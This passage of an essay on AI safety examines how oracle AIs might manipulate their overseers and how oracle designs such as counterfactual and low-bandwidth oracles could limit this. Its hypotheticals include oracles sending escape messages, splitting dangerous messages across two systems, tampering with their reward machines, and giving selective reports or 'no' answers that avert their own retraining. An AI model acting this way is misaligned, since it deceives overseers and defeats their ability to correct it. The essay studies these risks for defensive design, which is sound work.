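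### Falsehood, pressure and concealment

Another approach is to forbid particular methods, whatever the motive. A ban on falsehood would allow the warning and forbid calling a mediocre story brilliant. But it would also allow praising only the story's one good line, and it would allow the selective report, because every sentence in it is true.

Armstrong gives a good example of how selecting information can influence a decision. An ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, and he asks his valet for the family photo albums, which he won't have time to look through in full. If the valet puts flattering photos of one grandnephew on top, he can change the will without saying a word. Armstrong thinks the valet should bring a representative selection or, better still, first ask the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on.

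A ban on concealment would cover the valet. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They quote an influential account by Susser and colleagues, in which manipulation is intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Someone who doesn't know about the influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it.

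The selective report fails this test if the oracle was trying to reassure the overseer, but passes if the omission was an accident, because there was then no attempt to conceal. Dropping the word "attempt" would make the test cover accidental omissions, but it would then forbid almost everything, because people rarely understand why a system chose one sentence over another. Carroll and colleagues note that many AI systems may already be covert for this reason. Asking people whether they noticed any influence doesn't help much, since the question may prompt them to say yes.

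Openness doesn't make influence acceptable, either. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point to guilt trips, which can work even when the victim sees what is happening. An oracle could tell its overseer that sick children will have no one to check their doses if she takes it offline. That may be true, and the oracle hides nothing by saying it, but it puts pressure on her. Flattery can also work when it is recognized, because people may enjoy a compliment they know is exaggerated.

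Adding pressure to the list of forbidden methods would rule out the guilt trip, but it might also rule out true warnings that frighten people. If the patient asks what might happen, "you could bleed to death" is alarming and relevant. Kenton and colleagues have a similar problem with a definition that includes bypassing a person's rational deliberation. According to Carroll and colleagues, Kenton's group acknowledges that the definition is broad enough to label some innocent things as harmful, such as a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

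Armstrong's gentle conversation, from the first section, is a problem for any list of banned techniques, because a persuasive enough system doesn't need them. He concludes that we have to judge the result, by comparing what the person now believes, values or does with some ideal of what she should believe, value or do. That requires the system to work out most of what people value, and corrigibility then adds little, as with Carey and Everitt's algorithm.

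The argument assumes that the system is trying to bring about a particular result. It is much weaker for an oracle that isn't trying to do this, because such an oracle has no reason to look for another technique when one is ruled out. A list of bad techniques could still help catch habits that a system has picked up from human writing.

### Influence that the person would reject

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Christiano proposed a way to avoid both listing techniques and judging outcomes. Suppose his AI talks to him in order to make him value something, and he doesn't know that this is its purpose. If asked whether he wanted this, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation was. The influence is wrong because he doesn't approve of it.

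He also described a test in which the user asks the system what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If the system admits that it is trying to change the user's beliefs in a way the user doesn't currently endorse, the user objects, and a corrigible system stops. If it gives a misleading answer, the user asks related questions and looks for inconsistencies. To avoid being caught after enough of these questions, the system would have to construct an elaborate set of lies. Christiano hoped that this would leave no unclear cases between a system that cooperates and one that is plainly working to deceive its user.

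His optimism rests partly on an earlier essay, in which Christiano (2017) argues that a system can predict that someone would object to being misled without having a very accurate picture of her values. Judging whether a proposed action misleads someone should be easier than inventing a clever deception. And a system that only roughly understands what its overseer wants can still predict that she would want it to understand better, so it should help her correct it. Christiano calls this a broad *basin of attraction*, meaning that systems that start close enough to corrigible tend to become more so.

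Endorsement handles the three cases better than the other tests. The patient who asked about ibuprofen would approve of the warning. The overseer would object if she learned that the oracle had chosen its figures to reassure her. Most people who ask for an opinion of their writing would say they don't want false praise, although some might prefer encouragement.

It can still forbid things that an oracle should say. A manager who is proud of the dosing oracle may not want to hear about its failures, and he might object in advance to an answer designed to change his mind. If he is also its overseer, he especially needs that answer. One could ask what he would approve of after calm reflection, but then someone has to predict his response, and the prediction is much harder to check than a plain yes or no.

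Armstrong replied that this was a better version of corrigibility than he had seen, but that it relied heavily on the system informing the user well. He wrote that it is trivial to mislead someone with truthful answers. If the billionaire asked the valet what he was trying to achieve, the valet could say, perhaps truthfully, that he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

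He also thought the test would do little when people haven't yet formed the relevant preferences. In another of his examples, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity and asks for help deciding what makes a charity good. The adviser could stress low administrative costs, the greatest measurable benefit, the needs of people nearby or the suffering of animals. All of these fit the billionaire's vague ideas, and he might endorse any of them afterwards.

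Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that the adviser's motive could settle this. The adviser is serving itself if it stresses administrative costs because they make charities easier for it to evaluate, but it is trying to help if it stresses them because it has noticed that the billionaire is frugal. Ideally, it would describe the ways it could persuade him and ask which he approves of. This is sensible, but the adviser still has to choose which approaches to describe, and Shah agreed that testing for corrigibility in such a case would be hard.

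### Honest answers that lead to a false conclusion

Wei Dai, who has written widely on the philosophical problems of AI, objected with a case in which the AI has no bad motive. The AI tells Christiano that he should probably value something he currently doesn't, and offers to set out the arguments for and against. It is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument and too little to others. It also tries to make the arguments easy to understand, which happens to make them very convincing. Christiano could question it for as long as he liked, get honest answers and still end up with a false belief.

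Wei Dai added that the same could happen with beliefs about facts or decisions about what to do, which makes the case directly relevant to oracles. Suppose the dosing oracle gives the selective report because it sincerely believes that overall accuracy is the best measure of its performance and that errors in small groups of patients are mostly noise. If the overseer asks what it was trying to achieve, it truthfully answers that it was trying to tell her how well it was working, so there is no lie for her to find.

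She might still discover the problem by asking about children in particular, since an honest oracle would then give her the figure. Christiano's test therefore works better for an overseer who knows what to look for. It is weakest when she has come to share the oracle's mistaken judgement about what is important.

Wei Dai also asked to whom a system should be corrigible. If the standard is what the user wanted before the conversation, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pulls the system back towards the user's original view once it has convinced him of something false. If the standard is what the user wants now, there may be a basin, but the system can move it by changing what he wants.

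Christiano chose the current user. He accepted that the system, the user or anything else in the world could change the user's values. He aimed for the system to change them only in ways the user wanted, so that people would be no worse off than if they had reflected without it. People already make moral mistakes without AI, and he didn't expect an AI to eliminate them.

Wei Dai objected that a small error about how someone wants their values to develop could grow over time. Many people also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, so in practice the system's own tendencies would decide. Christiano agreed that these were open problems but regarded them as separate from corrigibility and less urgent. He pointed out that compulsory schooling and changes in work and religion have altered people's values for centuries, often in ways that nobody chose. Wei Dai thought that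 AI would have a much larger effect, because most communication between people might eventually pass through it.

By the end, they disagreed more about how serious the possible outcome was, and whether to call it a failure of corrigibility, than about what could happen. Christiano's classification seems too generous for the dosing oracle. A bias about which faults matter might be a separate problem in an adviser on moral philosophy, but in the dosing oracle it directly affects whether the overseer makes a correction.

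### The superintelligent messiah

A related thought experiment from the same online debate extends the worry from one conversation to a whole society. It begins with a messiah so wise and charismatic that his followers gladly do whatever he suggests. He sincerely wants to help them, listens to their criticism, tries to improve, explains his plans and never has to force anyone. His followers would probably call him corrigible, but he might decide that they should all drink cyanide, and they might happily agree.

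In the gentler, superintelligent version, an AI that acts only in ways people approve of ends war, hunger and disease. Most people then move into a virtual world and ask the AI to make it wonderful. They approve of every step and end up in permanent bliss. Later, the last moral philosopher on Earth notices that wild animals are still suffering. The people in the virtual world would once have wanted to help, but now they don't want to be disturbed, and the AI does as they wish. It didn't plan this result, and it was open with them throughout.

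One author has argued that manipulation isn't a natural category. People often influence each other subtly while honestly believing they are only being helpful, and an onlooker might call the same behaviour manipulative. An AI could do this too, on a much larger scale.

One critic answered that an AI that chooses its suggestions for their effect on people is doing exactly what corrigibility is supposed to exclude, whatever it thinks of its own motives. If the AI doesn't choose them that way, the critic said, it is unclear what is corrupting people. The author replied that an AI that seeks approval only for its next step leaves much else undecided, including where a long series of steps will lead. The critic objected that choosing the most approved action leaves nothing undecided.

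The critic was right that such a rule specifies what the AI should do at each step. But it doesn't settle whether people at the start would have accepted the last step, which was the author's main worry. The author did withdraw a stronger claim, that such an AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men.

Another participant gave an example closer to ordinary life. Someone asks an AI to help him live longer, and it converts him to a religion because members of a church tend to support one another. The overseer regards this as education and allows it. The participant thought that no objective standard separates manipulation from education, so an overseer has to judge for himself which one this is and may get it wrong.

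Corrigibility would still help in some versions of the story. If a corrigible messiah poisons a few followers and the others tell him to stop, he stops. The outcome then depends on how wise the followers are and how soon they notice. An oracle's influence can also build up gradually, although an oracle seems less dangerous than the messiah because it waits for questions and need not plan beyond the current answer. Someone who consults it every day for ten years takes many steps, each of which the last answer made attractive. If the answers share a bias, he can end up far from where he would have chosen to go, even though no single answer steered him there.

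### Can a system learn what people would approve of?

Christiano expects systems to learn corrigibility from human supervision, along with other useful features of good reasoning. In the 2017 essay, he gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, wants a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. In his view, a system that merely seems corrigible while weak might behave in unforeseen ways once it becomes more intelligent.

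Later critics have questioned whether the basin of attraction exists. Feedback can push a system towards corrigibility only if the feedback tracks corrigibility accurately, and overseers can't directly observe why a system chose an answer. They may reward an oracle whose selective reports look just as helpful as honest ones. Supporters of the 2025 proposal to make corrigibility a system's only goal have a similar doubt. They don't expect corrigibility to emerge from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences, so they would train for it directly. They think an almost corrigible system would help people fix its remaining faults, but this still depends on the system correctly judging which faults its overseers would want to hear about.

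A later commenter on Christiano's essay offers a revised standard based on what people would want if they knew everything relevant that the system knows and the system had not intentionally altered them. This removes the reward for changing people's wishes, because the altered wishes don't count. The selective report would also fail this standard, since a fully informed overseer would want to know the children's error rate. But the commenter admits that "intentionally" is hard to define, because the system's mere existence may change people. The standard also relies on the system's own estimate of what people would want, and Wei Dai's biased but honest adviser gets that estimate wrong.

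Overseers can avoid some of this guesswork by saying in advance what they want to know. Armstrong's valet could ask the billionaire for his criteria before opening the albums. Similarly, the hospital could require every performance report to give the error rate for each age group and any figure that has worsened since the last report. The selective report would then break a rule that anyone could check, whether the oracle was hiding something, had learned to be brief or sincerely thought the figure unimportant. The overseer would still depend on the oracle's judgement for any fault that nobody had thought to include in the rule.

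## Oracles that answer as if unread, or from a short list

A rule about what a report must contain makes omissions easier to catch, but it doesn't change any incentive the oracle has to leave things out. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes two designs that don't depend on a definition of manipulation. The *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose its answer from a short list.

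Both designs have to work under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. Whatever people ask, such an oracle gives an answer that gets it released. Its designers could prevent this by destroying every answer unread, but then the oracle would be useless.

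### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle works in separate rounds, which Armstrong and O'Rorke call episodes.

1. People ask about a quantity F that someone can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. It might hide one answer in a hundred, and the oracle can't predict which.
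4. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.
5. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and pays a reward according to a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore R = I · S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

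Suppose S is squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². Let h be the probability that the device hides the answer, and let m be the expected value of F when it does. The oracle's expected reward is

−h × [(o − m)² + the variance of F when nobody reads the answer].

The founder's oracle could reduce the second term, the uncertainty, by making her future more predictable. The counterfactual oracle can't, because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Its answer therefore changes neither m nor the variance, so it does best by setting o equal to m, the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

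The same holds for the other proper scoring rules that Armstrong and O'Rorke use. They take any smooth, strictly convex curve g and set S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The expected score is then the height at m of the tangent to the curve at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

An escape message earns the oracle nothing under this scheme. If people read the message, the oracle has already received a reward of 0. If the device hides it, it can't persuade anyone and scores badly as a forecast.

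People can ask several questions in one round by adding up the scores. They can also ask which outcome is most likely, and how likely it is. If an oracle names an outcome with probability p and reports p honestly, its expected score is g(p). When g increases with p, the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome.

### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the company makes 70% of what it would have made otherwise plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was the company in question, and it learned only from forecasts that nobody read.

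Company 20 would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, so a fully trained oracle predicts 6. Once people read that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8. The self-consistent answer p satisfies p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so it is 10.5.

During training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. By the formula, each published forecast ends up too low by 30% of the company's unread profit. If people asked about every company equally often, the mean squared error would settle at about 19. An investor could still use the forecasts to rank the companies, because publishing all 26 would raise every profit by the same 30%.

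The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone. The experiment therefore shows what kind of answer the design produces, but it is not evidence that the design would restrain a powerful oracle.

### Choosing from a short list

The designers of a low-bandwidth oracle draw up a list of answers they trust not to lead to its release. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For a longer list, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than that. People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens next.

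Suppose an oracle must pick, from a list of n companies, the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the chosen company's final rank. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best, 3/4 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

The reward can also depend on human judgement. If overseers want to know which research team to fund, they can fund the team the oracle names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle if they later think its team did better. This lets them ask about qualities they couldn't define in advance. But it rewards the oracle for naming the team that will most impress the overseers, which may not be the team that does the best work.

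The reward has to cover only one question, because otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe. Five bits allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, the combined answer could be dangerous even though each half is safe.

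This is safe if the designers can check the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they ask for the second half. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message that gets both of them released. The designers checked the 32 messages but not the 1,024 combinations, and messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together, just as some cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed.

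Because people read the answer, it can also affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*. To define this, they add a blank answer to the list, so that the oracle can say nothing. A question is top answer preserving if the answer that would have been best had the oracle said nothing is still the best one for it to give.

Suppose an oracle is rewarded for naming the more profitable of two companies. If it named neither, company A would make a profit of 10 and company B would make 9. If naming a company adds 0.5 to its profit, naming B raises B only to 9.5, so A is still the only right answer. If naming a company adds 3, A makes 13 to B's 9 when the oracle names A, and B makes 12 to A's 10 when it names B. Either answer would then be right, so the oracle's choice determines which company is more profitable. To tell these cases apart,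 the designers would need to know how strongly people react to the answer.

Shortening the list does not remove this problem. Suppose the founder's oracle may answer only in multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%. The list has only 11 entries, but they include 0%, 10%, 90% and 100%, so the oracle can still choose her future.

In a later simulation, an oracle predicted a number between −5 and 5 that depended partly on its prediction. Predictions very close to 2.5 made the scoring system falsely record a perfect result. An oracle limited to whole numbers never triggered this error, but in about half of the runs it settled on −3, which made the true value −4. An oracle that could answer in steps of a tenth found 2.5 and then gave only that answer. A counterfactual oracle, with a tenth of its answers hidden, soon learned to predict the correct value for when its answer goes unread.

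### Questions that a machine can score

The answers people read from a counterfactual oracle can only be as good as the scoring of its unread answers. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, the answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the device hides the answer. In *Contest*, which offered prizes for good questions, Armstrong (2019) adds that people can't have long discussions with either type of oracle to clarify what they mean.

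They can often get around this by committing in advance to a course of action. To compare research teams, for example, they could promise that whenever the device hides the answer, they will fund two randomly chosen teams and compare them a year later. They would then ask the oracle to predict which team would outperform the others most consistently.

A similar commitment could fix the dosing oracle's shutdown forecasts, where a false forecast went untested because it kept the oracle running. Suppose the overseers agree that whenever the device hides the forecasts, they will toss a coin to decide whether to keep the oracle or switch it off. The scoring system then tests the forecast for whichever option the coin selects, so the oracle does best by reporting both forecasts honestly. The drawback is that the hospital must occasionally make a serious decision at random.

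*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020) reports that the best questions for a counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. For example, one contestant suggested asking it to predict the best posts on a research forum over a future period. If the prediction was hidden, an automated system would later measure how closely it resembled the real posts. Otherwise, researchers would get something close to what they would have written, but sooner.

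Overseers could get performance reports by asking the oracle to predict what a human auditor would write. If the auditor would include the error rate for children, an accurate prediction would include it too. The oracle would no longer decide what to leave out, though it would still leave out anything the auditor omitted.

Predicting what people would write carries another risk. One contestant proposed committing to write, a week later, the most useful message one could send back to oneself, and asking the oracle to predict that message. But if the device hides the answer and a hostile AI takes over during the week, the hostile AI would write the message. An oracle that foresaw this would predict the hostile AI's message and deliver it to readers in the ordinary case, where the device hides nothing. It would pass on another system's manipulation even though its only goal is accuracy.

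The contestant concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that can give long answers. Another participant thought this was too sweeping, partly because the hostile AI would have to make an effort in its own world to benefit a different one, where the device hadn't hidden the answer. The contestant also worried about messages passed back in stages from further in the future. Both designs could carry such messages, though a short list leaves less room for them.

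### Learning from hidden answers

In machine learning terms, hiding an answer means selecting it for training, as Wei Dai explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). The oracle keeps learning, so it can eventually adjust when the world changes. Because the device selects answers for training only after the oracle has given them, the oracle can't do well on training questions and behave differently on the rest.

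Wei Dai at first thought an oracle could not tamper with its score if the scoring system only had to compare two numbers. Alex Turner objected that a physical machine still computes the score, and that the oracle might find a way to interfere with that machine. Wei Dai later changed his mind. An oracle that minimises its recorded error behaves exactly like one that minimises its real error until it gets a chance to tamper with the record. Even an oracle that minimises its real error might try to change the event to match its forecast. The designers need one that minimises its error while treating the event as beyond its influence, and the discussion left open whether training could reliably produce such an oracle.

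Michaël Trazzi's essay *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* prompted a debate about the more practical difficulty of training the oracle. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 hidden answers. Under the paper's rule, it also gets a reward of 0 for every answer that people read, and it might learn from those zeros as if they measured the quality of the answers. The suggested remedy was to train the oracle well before anyone uses it, and afterwards to skip the update whenever people read an answer. The network in the company experiment already learned only from hidden answers.

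### A stake in later questions

Trazzi also pointed out that after the oracle shuts down, an almost identical version of it will probably face a similar question. If the oracle has a stake in how well that version does, it still has a reason to get itself released.

A reader raised much the same problem under *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the designs. If the oracle answers every question with an escape message, the reader argued, somebody will eventually read one. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before this happens, so an oracle that maximises its reward for the episode gains nothing. The reader asked whether this assumes that the AI will cooperate. Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward, so they can confine it to one episode and, if the oracle needs training, train it the same way.

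But choosing a system's reward doesn't determine the goal it will have after training. Wei Dai lists this *inner alignment* problem among those that the counterfactual design leaves unsolved. In the discussion of his post, one participant imagined a training method that scrambles the oracle's parameters after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. Each update depends only on the current question, but over a long enough time the method will tend to keep an oracle that goes on succeeding, perhaps one that uses today's answer to get an easier question tomorrow.

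Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes that reduce the error on the current question. An oracle that gives a less accurate answer now to gain an advantage later has a larger error on the current question, so gradient descent should push it away from doing this. Another participant still thought it plausible that training would produce systems with longer-term goals, because such goals might be simpler or easier to learn. The paper's experiment can't settle this because its network had no way to plan for later questions.

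Even an oracle with no stake in later questions might choose an escape message if it treated its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles chose. If earlier oracles of the same type faced the same choice, choosing the escape message would be evidence that they chose it too, and that one of them may already be free and about to release this one. The choice wouldn't cause the release, but it would make the oracle think release more likely. The design therefore seems to need an oracle that considers only what its answer causes.

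### Several oracles at once

When the device hides one oracle's answer, people may still read another's. Suppose that when the device hides oracle A's forecast for company 20, the staff ask oracle B and publish its forecast. This example ignores the small chance that the device hides both. Oracle B predicts 6, as before, and the company makes 7.8. Oracle A therefore learns to predict 7.8, the result when its own forecast is hidden. On an ordinary day, people read 7.8 and the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8, or 8.88. With more oracles in the queue, oracle A's forecast would approach 10.5.

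For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rorke forbid asking a question again after its answer has been hidden. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people would follow this rule, because people want answers and can always rephrase a question. One company also can't enforce the rule on another. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, so the two can settle only on a self-consistent forecast.

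For company 20, two such oracles would both predict 10.5, which is at least correct. But if people asked them about the founder's startup, their predictions could drift down from 0.4 to 0.1 as each oracle adjusted to the other. Neither would have chosen the pessimistic answer for its effect, but the founder would be no better off than if one of them had.

This would not happen if every oracle's answers were hidden on the same occasions, but rival companies would have to share a random device. Another suggestion was to let the oracle assume that all of its future answers will be hidden too. Armstrong thought this would make its forecasts depend on a very unlikely world full of frustrated users. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, three in a row will be hidden only once in a million times. Rubi and Johannes think the oracle would have to predict a world in which nobody can build oracles.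 They don't know how to train for that, and such a world might be too different from ours for some of the forecasts to be useful.

### Answers about a world where nobody read them

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle describes a world where nobody has read its answer, and anyone who reads the answer is no longer in that world. Armstrong had conceded something similar in *Contest*, writing that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers. The founder's 0.4 chance, for instance, assumes the answer is unread, so it stops being correct once she reads it. Heitzig's set-valued answers avoid this because they take the reader's reaction into account.

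The objection is weaker when people want to know whether they need to act. The intensive care patient's risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the doctors would not give the extra care without seeing a forecast, a counterfactual oracle predicts 90%. The doctors read this and give the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%. The forecast no longer matches the patient's risk, but the doctors needed it to decide whether to give the extra care.

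The device would also have to hide some of these forecasts. A patient whose forecast it hid would go without extra care and probably die. A hospital could hardly accept this, so the design is better suited to questions where an occasional missing answer does little harm.

### The influence that each design leaves

The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for steering its readers, however long its answers are. If its goal really is limited to the reward for the current question, it gains nothing by flattering a user or reassuring an overseer. Its answers still affect people, sometimes badly. For example, the oracle might honestly estimate how likely a bank run would be if nobody read the estimate, and a newspaper may start the run by publishing that estimate.

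The low-bandwidth oracle is still rewarded for steering, but it can steer less with each answer. It can't write a threat or a persuasive argument unless the designers put one on the list, but it can choose the permitted answer whose effect brings it the most reward. One bit may be enough to prevent a correction. Suppose an overseer asks whether to retrain the dosing oracle, and "no" brings more reward because she will then judge the oracle's performance more favourably. Limiting the list to "yes" and "no" doesn't prevent the oracle from answering "no".

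Designers could combine the two approaches, so that an oracle that escaped the limits on its incentives would still have few answers to choose from. But the combination would not fulfil the duty to report faults. An oracle scored on the number people asked for has no incentive to mention that its database is out of date. An oracle limited to a short list can give a warning only if the designers included one, and they would still have to reward it for choosing the warning at the right time.

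Overseers can ask a counterfactual oracle about its faults directly, if they know what to ask. For example, they could ask how many dosing errors next month's audit will find, and run the audit even when the device hides the answer. If the design works as intended, the oracle has no reason to understate the number, even if the overseers would retrain it after reading the answer.

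## Training that never rewards the effects of an answer

The counterfactual oracle learns from what happens after it answers, so someone has to hide some of its answers. Developers could instead train an oracle on a fixed set of past records and never reward or penalize it for the effects of its answers. They would also have to ignore those effects when choosing which version of the oracle to keep, because that choice is a form of training too.

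### How selection rewards influence

A news service might score its recommendation system on how well it predicts which articles people will click. The system can raise its score by learning what people like, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find out when training leads a model to use the second method.

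In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average 0, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

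Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn this trick, because each update reduces only the error on the current step, where 0 is always the best prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models that happened to predict above 0.5 had lower errors at the time of comparison, so they were copied more often. Large populations often ended up using the trick, even though the measure of error had not changed.

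In a second test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. Training rewarded only the current step, so the agent should have learned not to cooperate. Selection again produced agents that cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperative agents without selection. In three of five Q-learning runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The agent seldom changed its behaviour, so cooperation usually followed earlier cooperation, and the method credited the current choice with points that came from the previous one.

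The same team simulated a news service in which seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic, and people who dislike what they see visit less often. Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner, but they also changed people's interests more and altered the mix of users faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection increased these changes only above 60% accuracy, so a developer who tested only recommenders below that accuracy would have missed the effect.

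One remedy was to keep moving the models between copies of the simulated world, so that another model got the benefit when one changed its surroundings. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not in the news service. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later reduced the drift in a similar simulation, though some remained.

An oracle's developers could make the same mistake without any unusual training method. Suppose a company releases twenty versions of the dosing oracle and keeps the four with the fewest reported errors. One version words its answers so confidently that nurses stop double-checking them. The nurses then report fewer errors, so the company keeps that version. The company has selected for answers that discourage checking, even though nobody trained the oracle to give them.

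### Separating claims from facts

Bengio and colleagues designed their Scientist AI to keep the effects of its answers out of training. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, and their design keeps only the intelligence in full. Each question has exactly one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so an oracle that always gave this number could not choose an answer for its effect. A real network only approximates the number, which leaves some room for error.

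The correct probability is the *Bayesian posterior*. Calculating it requires giving every possible theory a starting weight, higher for simpler theories, and then adjusting each weight by how well the theory explains the data. The posterior is the average of the theories' predictions using these weights. Nobody can calculate this exactly for theories about the whole world, so the designers train a network to approximate it.

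Designers also have to decide what counts as data. Most text records what people claimed, wanted or tried to make others believe, and a system trained to continue such text may learn to do the same. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore requires a label on every record. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something someone said, with the source and date. For example, the data would include "The maker's leaflet stated in 2024 that the drug is safe for children", and the predictor would have to give a probability that the drug is in fact safe for them.

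Suppose the drug has an even chance of being safe. Its maker would certainly call it safe if it were, and would do so with 90% probability if it weren't. A leaflet from the maker calling the drug safe then raises the probability that it is safe only to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. A trial then records a severe reaction, which has a 10% chance if the drug is safe and a 60% chance if it isn't. The probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.54), or about 16%. A system that imitated leaflets might still call the drug safe.

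A second network, called the Explainer, proposes possible causes of what the records show. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible causes, so the predictor practises estimating whether the claim is true. The designers expect "the drug is safe" to come to mean that the drug is safe, and not merely that people would say so, because one fact can explain many leaflets, trials and translations. They offer this as an assumption to test. They also list requirements for the labelling process but don't supply a finished method.

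### What training may not use

The main requirement is that a predictor is never rewarded or penalised for the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among trained versions. It would forbid the company from choosing among its twenty dosing oracles by the errors reported after release.

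*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also states the requirement mathematically. Take any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past alone and that the starting assumptions can't tell apart from the original. Call the swap σ, and let σQ be the predictor Q with its questions relabelled to match. Training is *consequence-invariant* if every such swap leaves its probabilities unchanged:

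P(next predictor is σQ′ | current one is σQ) = P(next predictor is Q′ | current one is Q).

A training process that favoured predictors for making a coin land heads would fail this test, because swapping heads and tails would change which predictors it favoured.

The paper applies the same symmetry to a finished predictor. A counter moves up or down by one at each step, and its chance of moving up equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is correct, so requiring accuracy alone wouldn't stop the predictor from steering the counter. To bring the counter to 10, it could announce 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. But if swapping up and down makes no difference to the predictor, then a predictor that announces 75% at 5 must announce 25% at −5, which makes the counter more likely to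 move away from 10, so it can't bring the counter to 10 from every starting point.

The oracle could still hold the counter at 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection depends on how many suitable swaps exist, which the paper leaves open. It is unclear how much the symmetry would rule out for a question like whether overseers will retrain the oracle.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose the dosing oracle predicts that its overseer will retrain it if she learns about its errors with children. Training rewards that prediction for matching the posterior, but it doesn't reward any answer for preventing the retraining. The oracle can therefore predict which answers would reassure her without having learned to favor them.

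Developers may include records of what happened after release as ordinary evidence in the data for a later training run. The next predictor can learn from them how people react to answers. But the developers must not use these records to choose the predictor whose answers had the effects they preferred.

### The program around the predictor

An ordinary program, called the scaffold, decides which of the predictor's answers to release. It may take consequences into account, but only through explicit rules that people can audit. For the founder's startup, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent answers, it could work as follows.

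1. The designers name a harm to avoid, such as the founder being unable to repay her loans.
2. The program asks the predictor how likely this harm is after each possible answer, and if it gives no answer. Suppose the estimates are 20% after 0.1, 8% after 0.8, 5% after 0.9 and 12% after no answer.
3. It picks the self-consistent answer with the lowest risk, which is 0.9.
4. It compares the risk of releasing that answer with the risk of withholding it. Here 5% is below 12%, so it releases 0.9.

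If 0.1 had been the only self-consistent answer, the odds of harm would have risen from 12:88 to 20:80, an increase of about 83%. A program that allowed an increase of at most 50% would have withheld the answer.

This is steering, since the program picks 0.9 for its effect on the founder. But overseers can read the rule, argue about it and change it, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a network's weights.

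The check has two weaknesses that matter for correction. The first is that it never counts silence as a harm, because it compares every answer with silence. If the dosing oracle says nothing about its outdated database, the check does not flag the omission. The paper acknowledges that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis, and a nurse waiting for an urgent dose is in such a situation.

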